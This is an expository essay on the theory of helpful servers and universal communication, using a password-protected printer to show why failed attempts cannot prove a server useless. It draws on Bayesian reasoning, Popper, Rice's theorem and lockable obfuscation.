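A user with prior probabilities can draw conclusions long before it has excluded every alternative. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: the printer is dead and behaves like the trivial server T, or it is helpful but needs a 20-bit password that somebody chose at random. The user tries m different passwords, and nothing happens. A dead printer would be silent with probability 1. If N = 2²⁰ is the number of passwords, a protected printer would be silent with probability 1 − m/N, as in the proof of Theorem 4.25. By Bayes' theorem,

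Pr[helpful | m failures] = (1 − m/N) / ((1 − m/N) + 1) = (N − m) / (2N − m).

| Share of passwords tried | Time at one a second | Probability that the printer is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 passwords (about 0.1%) | 17 minutes | 0.4998 |
| 50% | 6 days | 0.33 |
| 90% | 11 days | 0.09 |
| 99% | 12 days | 0.01 |
| All | 12 days | 0 |

After 1,000 failures, the user has learned almost nothing. Later failures are stronger evidence because each rules out a larger share of the remaining passwords. The first wrong guess lowers the odds that the printer is helpful by about one part in a million, while a wrong guess with only two passwords left halves those odds.

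Suppose the printer is an ordinary one, as in the objection, and the user thinks there is a 90% chance that it reads one of ten common formats, a 5% chance that it is dead, and a 5% chance that it is helpful only in some outlandish way, for instance when given a long password. The user tries all ten formats without success. This rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at 50% each. Ten failures have raised the probability of a dead printer from 5% to 50%, which is strong evidence. But the next thousand failures will hardly change that probability, because the user would expect them whether the printer is dead or needs something outlandish.

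Now suppose another user starts with a 9.9% probability that the printer is dead and a 0.1% probability that it is outlandish. After the same ten failures, this user is 99% sure that the printer is dead. The two users disagree because they started with different ratios between these two probabilities, and the failures didn't change either ratio.

The problem gets worse if the user has no upper limit on the length of the password. It can still give every length some probability, as long as the total is 1. Let two users both start with even odds between a dead printer and a protected one, and let both try every password of up to 20 bits without success:

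- The first thinks that a password of ℓ bits has probability 2⁻ˡ, so each length is half as likely as the one before. It now puts the probability that the printer is helpful at about one in a million.
- The second gives length ℓ the probability 1/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)), which falls off more slowly. It still gives the printer a chance of 1 in 22.

To bring that chance down to 1 in 100, the second user would have to try every password of up to 98 bits, which at one a second takes about 20 billion trillion years. Both users would approach certainty if they could go on forever, because the probability of the lengths they haven't tried shrinks towards zero. But after any finite number of tries, their beliefs still depend heavily on their prior probabilities.

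This is consistent with the earlier result that no finite test can separate useless servers from helpful ones, because that result concerns the worst case. A user who gives up when the probability of a helpful printer falls below 1% will reject every helpful printer whose password it hasn't tried by then. It accepts these errors because such printers are rare under its prior. If the prior is accurate, the user will seldom be wrong, but an adversary who picks the printer can make it wrong every time.

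Juba and Sudan similarly caution that Bayesian methods offer little guidance on how to choose a prior, and no guarantee of how well they will work with a bad one. They modelled their own theory on PAC-Bayes, a branch of machine learning in which guarantees weaken gradually as the prior gets worse. But their guarantee covers how soon the user succeeds with a helpful server, not the accuracy of a judgement that a server is useless.

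### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in more general terms. A familiar maxim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan helped to popularise, holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Bayesians reply that it must be, at least a little. Let H be the claim that some message would get a page out of the printer, and let E be the event that the next attempt produces one. The probability of H is an average of what it would be after a success and after a failure:

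Pr[H] = Pr[E] · Pr[H | E] + Pr[not E] · Pr[H | not E].

A success would raise the probability of H to 1. The current probability of H is the average of its values after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A failure must therefore lower the probability of H, unless the user was already certain of H or certain that the next attempt would fail.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), applies this reasoning to fossils. If finding an intermediate form would be evidence that two species share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence against it. But that evidence may be extremely weak, since few organisms leave fossils. A thousand wrong passwords are the same kind of evidence. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is sound advice as a warning against making too much of such failures.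 It is literally true when the attempts had no chance of succeeding. If the password has 40 bits and the user's software never sends more than 30, every attempt will fail whether or not the printer is helpful, so the probability of H does not change.

Karl Popper argues in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a pure existence claim, such as "There are white ravens", can't be falsified, because it isn't limited to any place or time and nobody can search the whole universe. In a later essay he gave an example that resembles a password. He supposed that there is a finite series of Latin couplets that makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. No number of failed recitals refutes this claim, which has the same form as "Some message gets a page out of this printer".

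Popper's point applies only when the search has no limit. Anyone can refute the existence claim "there is a white raven in this room" by looking around the room. Similarly, if the printer's passwords are limited to 20 bits, "some message works" becomes a claim about 1,048,576 cases, which can be refuted by checking each one.

For claims without a limit, Popper would not have accepted the Bayesian calculation as a substitute, because he denied that evidence can make a universal law probable. He held that we can only test such a law severely and keep it as long as it survives. For example, the law "No message will ever get a page out of this printer" passes a severe test if the printer prints nothing with the manufacturer's own driver and a new cartridge, because a working printer would almost certainly have printed. Trying a thousandth random password hardly tests the law. Popper and the Bayesians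 therefore largely agree on which failures matter, but disagree about whether those failures make it probable that the printer is dead.

### Where the assumption comes from

The person at the office printer can justifiably call it broken if it really is one of the ordinary kinds. Likewise, the user's reasoning about three printers, 20-bit passwords, learnable strategies and prior odds was valid given the assumptions about which servers the user might face. This leaves open whether the failures could also have justified those assumptions.

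Failures can refute some assumptions about which servers are possible. A user who was sure that its printer was S₀ or S₁ will learn after two bad verdicts that it was mistaken. But failures can't show that a class is complete. However many failures the user has recorded with a useless server N from its class, some hybrid outside the class would have produced the same record with the same probability, so the record gives no reason to prefer N to the hybrid. If a Bayesian user gave the hybrid a small prior probability, the failures leave the ratio between the hybrid's probability and N's unchanged, and if the prior was zero, no failure will ever raise it.

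The user has to learn about the class in other ways, such as from manuals, technical standards or other people's experience. Juba and Sudan suggest that users and servers form their beliefs by generalising from many encounters. This can go wrong if some of those encounters were failures. Suppose a user has tried the same three formats on 200 printers and got 180 of them to print. It may conclude that all working printers read one of these formats and that one printer in ten is dead. But some of the 20 that didn't print may read only a fourth format, which the user never tried. To know that they were dead, the user would need other evidence, such as a technician finding burnt-out motors inside them.

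## Whether closer observation or reading the server's program would settle it

A technician who finds burnt-out motors has seen far more than the users in most of these examples, who learned only whether each page came out right. Perhaps one bit of feedback is too little. Could a user recognise a useless printer by watching everything that happens around it, or by reading its program?

More detailed feedback can shorten a search, as it did for the linear strategies when the signal also identified a wrong bit. That signal helps because it depends on what the right reply would have been, whereas a password-protected printer gives no hint of the password.

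Until the user sends the password, more detailed feedback would not help them tell a protected printer from a dead one. The password proof compares whole runs, not just verdicts, and the runs with the two printers are the same up to that point. We could replace the one-bit signal with a photograph of every page, a score out of 100, or a written report from an expert who inspects the output tray. Each of these depends only on what happens in the world, so it would be the same for both printers. The photographs, for example, would all show blank paper.

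### A fully visible world

Goldreich and colleagues consider an extreme case, a transparent world, which sends the user its complete state at the end of every round. A user that can compute the running verdict R′ can then work out for itself how things are going. Theorem 4.11 states that if a computer can list the strategies in 𝒰, and every server in a class is helpful relative to 𝒰, a single user achieves the goal with all of those servers. It needs no more computing power than some fixed strategy in 𝒰 and the calculation of R′ require. (The proof relies on the same step as Theorem 4.10, so the earlier reservation about loose cables applies here too.)

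The theorem guarantees success with helpful servers but gives the user no way to recognise unhelpful ones. The system's state consists of the internal states of the world, the user and the server, and the messages in transit between them. If the world is transparent, the user can see the world's state, but the server's remains hidden.

Suppose the user could also see the printer's memory. By Definition 4.23, a password-protected server doesn't update its state after a wrong guess, so the user would see no change. A dead printer's memory could have the same contents. The two printers differ only in how they would respond to a message the user hasn't sent.

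Real machines often reveal more than the model allows. A printer might compare the password with the message one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. Each correct character before the mismatch would then delay the rejection slightly, so a user with a precise enough clock could find a five-character password one character at a time, in at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 attempts instead of about a trillion. If a printer takes equally long over every rejection, though, timing doesn't help, so a user who measures no differences can't conclude that there is no password.

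### Resets and test pages

Goldreich and colleagues call a server resettable if a special message from the user returns it to its initial state, and a class of servers uniformly resettable if the same message works for every server in it (Definition 5.7). Resetting prevents earlier mistakes from affecting later attempts. The printer that locks permanently after a malformed file is unhelpful, but it would be helpful if switching it off and on unlocked it, because a user could always start by doing that.

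Resets also make failures easier to interpret. Without one, data left over from an earlier format may cause a blank page. A reset rules out leftover data in the printer's memory as the cause. If the printer uses no randomness and receives nothing from the world, it will also respond to the same messages in the same way after every reset. The user then need not repeat a failed attempt, though that attempt tested only one strategy.

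Proposition 5.8 describes a benefit for delegated computations. If the problem has a program checker, a user that resets its server before each question can get answers from any server in a uniformly resettable class of helpful ones. (A computer must also be able to list the servers and work out how many errors each may cause.)

A helpful server may give some wrong answers before it answers reliably, and resetting it could bring those answers back every time. The user therefore asks the same question in many sessions after each reset and takes the majority answer. Suppose the server causes at most b errors on average. With 6b sessions, a wrong majority requires at least 3b errors, which happens with probability at most 1/3. (Goldreich and colleagues use 3b sessions, which is too few to guarantee this bound.) The user repeats the whole vote more often for later questions, so that its ith answer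 is wrong with probability at most 1/(i + 1)². These bounds add up to about 0.64, so a user with the right strategy for its server gives fewer than one wrong answer on average over an endless run.

Resetting a password-protected printer doesn't help the user find the password, because a wrong guess does no damage that a reset could undo. A dead printer can also have a power switch, and it will be just as silent after a restart.

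A user can also limit the harm from failure by practising. In an exploration session, the user asks the world for a task that the user has chosen (Definition 5.6), much as someone might print a test page before a 500-page report. Theorem 5.9 relies on the fact that a strategy that fails with a given server will fail on some task no larger than some fixed size, even if the real jobs are much larger. The user works through the possible tests in order of size, spending about half of its rounds on them and the rest on real work. It resets the server before every session, so the server responds to a test exactly as it would to a real job.

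In the simplest case of the proof, suppose that the right strategy is in place i on the list and that N different tests are small enough to expose all the earlier strategies. The user then makes at most 2iN errors, counting both tests and real jobs. If the right format is fifth on the list and N is 100, the limit is 1,000 errors, however large the real jobs are. But the user knows neither i nor N, so it can't use this limit, or the earlier one, to decide when to give up on the printer.

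Test pages can still save a lot of real ones. Suppose a real job takes 300 rounds, a test takes three, and the user tries a new 20-bit password in every session. It can run 100 tests for each real job, so a search through all the passwords takes just as many guesses but spoils about 10,400 real jobs instead of more than a million.

### What the program's text reveals

Reading the printer's program can settle whether any message will produce a page, which no finite number of failed trials can do. If the program contains the line "if the message begins with 0110, print the rest", the user knows what to send without a single failed attempt. If it contains no instruction that could move the print head, the user knows that no message will produce a page.

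However, no procedure does this for every program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends on what a program computes and not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Helpfulness for printing is such a property.

A direct proof for printers uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. Given any P, we can build a printer with a counter that goes up by one each round. Each round, the printer runs P from the beginning for as many steps as the counter shows. If P stops within that many steps, the printer prints the bit it has received. Otherwise it sends only empty messages.

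If P eventually stops, the counter reaches the required number from any starting value. The printer then spoils only finitely many pages, so it is helpful. If P never stops, the printer behaves like the trivial server forever. A procedure that could recognise useless printers from their programs would therefore decide whether P stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

The reader faces the same asymmetry as the user who sends files. If P stops, the reader can prove that the printer is helpful by running P until it does. If P is still running after a billion steps, it may stop at the next one, so the long run doesn't prove that the printer is unhelpful.

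Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is useless, as the example with no instruction for the print head shows. The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A real printer has only finitely many states, so a reader could in principle check them all, but this is hopeless for all but the smallest machines unless the program's structure allows a shortcut. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

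### A password that the reader can't find

Obfuscation deliberately makes a program hard to read, by rewriting it so that it works as before but its text reveals as little else as possible. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that a strong form of obfuscation is impossible for programs in general. But in 2017, two papers independently achieved it for a large class of programs that includes password checks: *Lockable Obfuscation*, by Goyal, Koppula and Waters, and *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, by Wichs and Zirdelis.

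The programs in this class have three ingredients: a computation P, a secret lock value α and a hidden message m. Given an input x, the obfuscated program outputs m if P(x) = α and a rejection symbol otherwise. If someone picks α at random, independently of P and m, and keeps it secret, the text reveals nothing about P and m except their sizes. More exactly, there is an efficient simulator Sim that receives only these sizes and produces imitation texts, such that

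Obf(P, m, α) ≈ Sim(|P|, |m|).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides, except with negligible probability.

Neither team discusses helpful servers, but their result applies to them directly. Consider two printers:

- In the first, P returns the opening bits of the user's message, and m is the routine for printing. If a message begins with α, the program releases the routine and the printer prints the rest.
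- In the second, P returns only zeros, whatever the user sends, and m is meaningless filler. A random α almost certainly isn't all zeros, so no message releases anything.

If P and m have the same sizes in both printers, each printer's text is indistinguishable from the same simulator's output, so no efficient reader can tell the two texts apart. But the first printer is helpful, while the second doesn't contain a routine for printing. An efficient reader therefore can't determine from the text whether the printer is helpful, or whether it has the software it would need to print.

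(There is a small qualification. As Goyal, Koppula and colleagues (2020), in *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation*, explain, the 2017 constructions are only statistically correct, which leaves a tiny probability that the obfuscated program behaves wrongly.)

The guarantee depends on an unproven assumption called learning with errors. Suppose someone has a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about them, with arithmetic modulo some whole number and a small random error in each equation. Without the errors, anyone could recover the numbers with school algebra. With them, the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the equations from random ones. Cryptographers regard this assumption as standard, but a fast algorithm for telling them apart would remove the guarantee. According to *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption*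 (2022), all constructions known by then required either learning with errors or indistinguishability obfuscation, a tool that hides which of two equivalent programs a piece of obfuscated code came from.

The password must also be unpredictable. Goyal and colleagues choose it uniformly at random, while Wichs and Zirdelis allow other distributions, provided that the password remains hard enough to predict for someone who knows the computation P. This requirement is unavoidable because a reader with the text can run it on guesses without involving the printer, and a common marker such as %PDF- would probably be among the first guesses. At a million runs a second, trying every password would take about a second for 20 bits, 13 days for 40 bits, and 38 billion years for 80 random bits.

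A long enough search would therefore find the password, but no amount of computing time removes the limit set by Rice's theorem. However, the theorem doesn't identify which printers a given reader will fail to classify, whereas obfuscation provides a way to make such printers.

Wichs and Zirdelis ask why it matters that such a program works correctly on every input if its users can't find an input that makes it do anything. They answer that some users may have extra information about the password. The program works for those users and reveals nothing to everyone else. Similarly, a helpful server with a strong password can be useful to a colleague who has the password but appear to do nothing for everyone else, even people who have read its program.

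All this assumes that the printer actually runs the program it displays. A printer that can print could display the program of one that can't, and no one could detect the substitution from its messages alone.

### Limits that need no trial

A printer with no ink, motor or print head cannot print, whatever password it receives. Likewise, someone who knows that a server lacks a necessary resource can conclude, without sending it anything, that it will fail. This conclusion covers every strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

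Suppose a user receives a file of 1,000 bits in the evening and must return it to the world the next morning. The file may be any string of that length. The user has 100 bits of memory and wants to store the rest on a server, which has 800. Overnight, nothing else retains any information about the file. The inference then runs as follows:

1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files.
2. The user and the server have 900 bits of memory between them, so by morning they can be in at most 2⁹⁰⁰ different states.
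3. For any given coin tosses, what they return depends only on their state, so they can return at most 2⁹⁰⁰ different files.
4. If the world picks the file at random, they therefore return the right one with probability at most 2⁹⁰⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This argument does not depend on the server's language or on whether it has a password. A hybrid server with 800 bits of memory fails too, and so does a server whose program nobody can read. Here the user deduces the failures from a limit on the server, whereas the earlier attempts at a diagnosis tried to infer a lack of ability from observed failures.

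The conclusion that the server is unhelpful for this goal is relative to users with 100 bits of memory. A user with 200 bits could keep 200 bits of the file and store the other 800 on the server, so the same server would be helpful to that user. However much memory the user has, the server can't hold an arbitrary 1,000-bit file on its own. But if only a million different files were possible, and both parties had agreed on a numbering in advance, 20 bits would be enough.

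Limits on access to information work in a similar way. No server can help a user predict coin tosses if neither receives any information about the coin (Example 3.6). Goldreich and colleagues then change the example so that the world sends each result to the server and the user has two rounds to report it. A suitable server can now help the user succeed with probability 1. Whether a server could help therefore depends on whether it is connected to the coin, which an inspector can check without asking for any predictions.

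Limits on computing time are harder to use. The time hierarchy theorem shows that, for suitable limits on running time, there are problems that no algorithm can solve within the limit. If a user and a server together have too few steps for such a problem, the user can rule out success. But for most problems that people want to solve, nobody has proved a strong enough lower bound on the time needed, so a slow server might still succeed by using a fast method that no one else knows.

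In each case, the user needs a reliable source for the limit. The server's behaviour can't provide it, since a server with 2,000 bits of memory can imitate one with 800. Someone has to open the case and count the memory chips, or have good reason to trust the manufacturer's specification. They also have to count everything the server can reach, because an 800-bit server with a network connection may be able to store the file on another machine.
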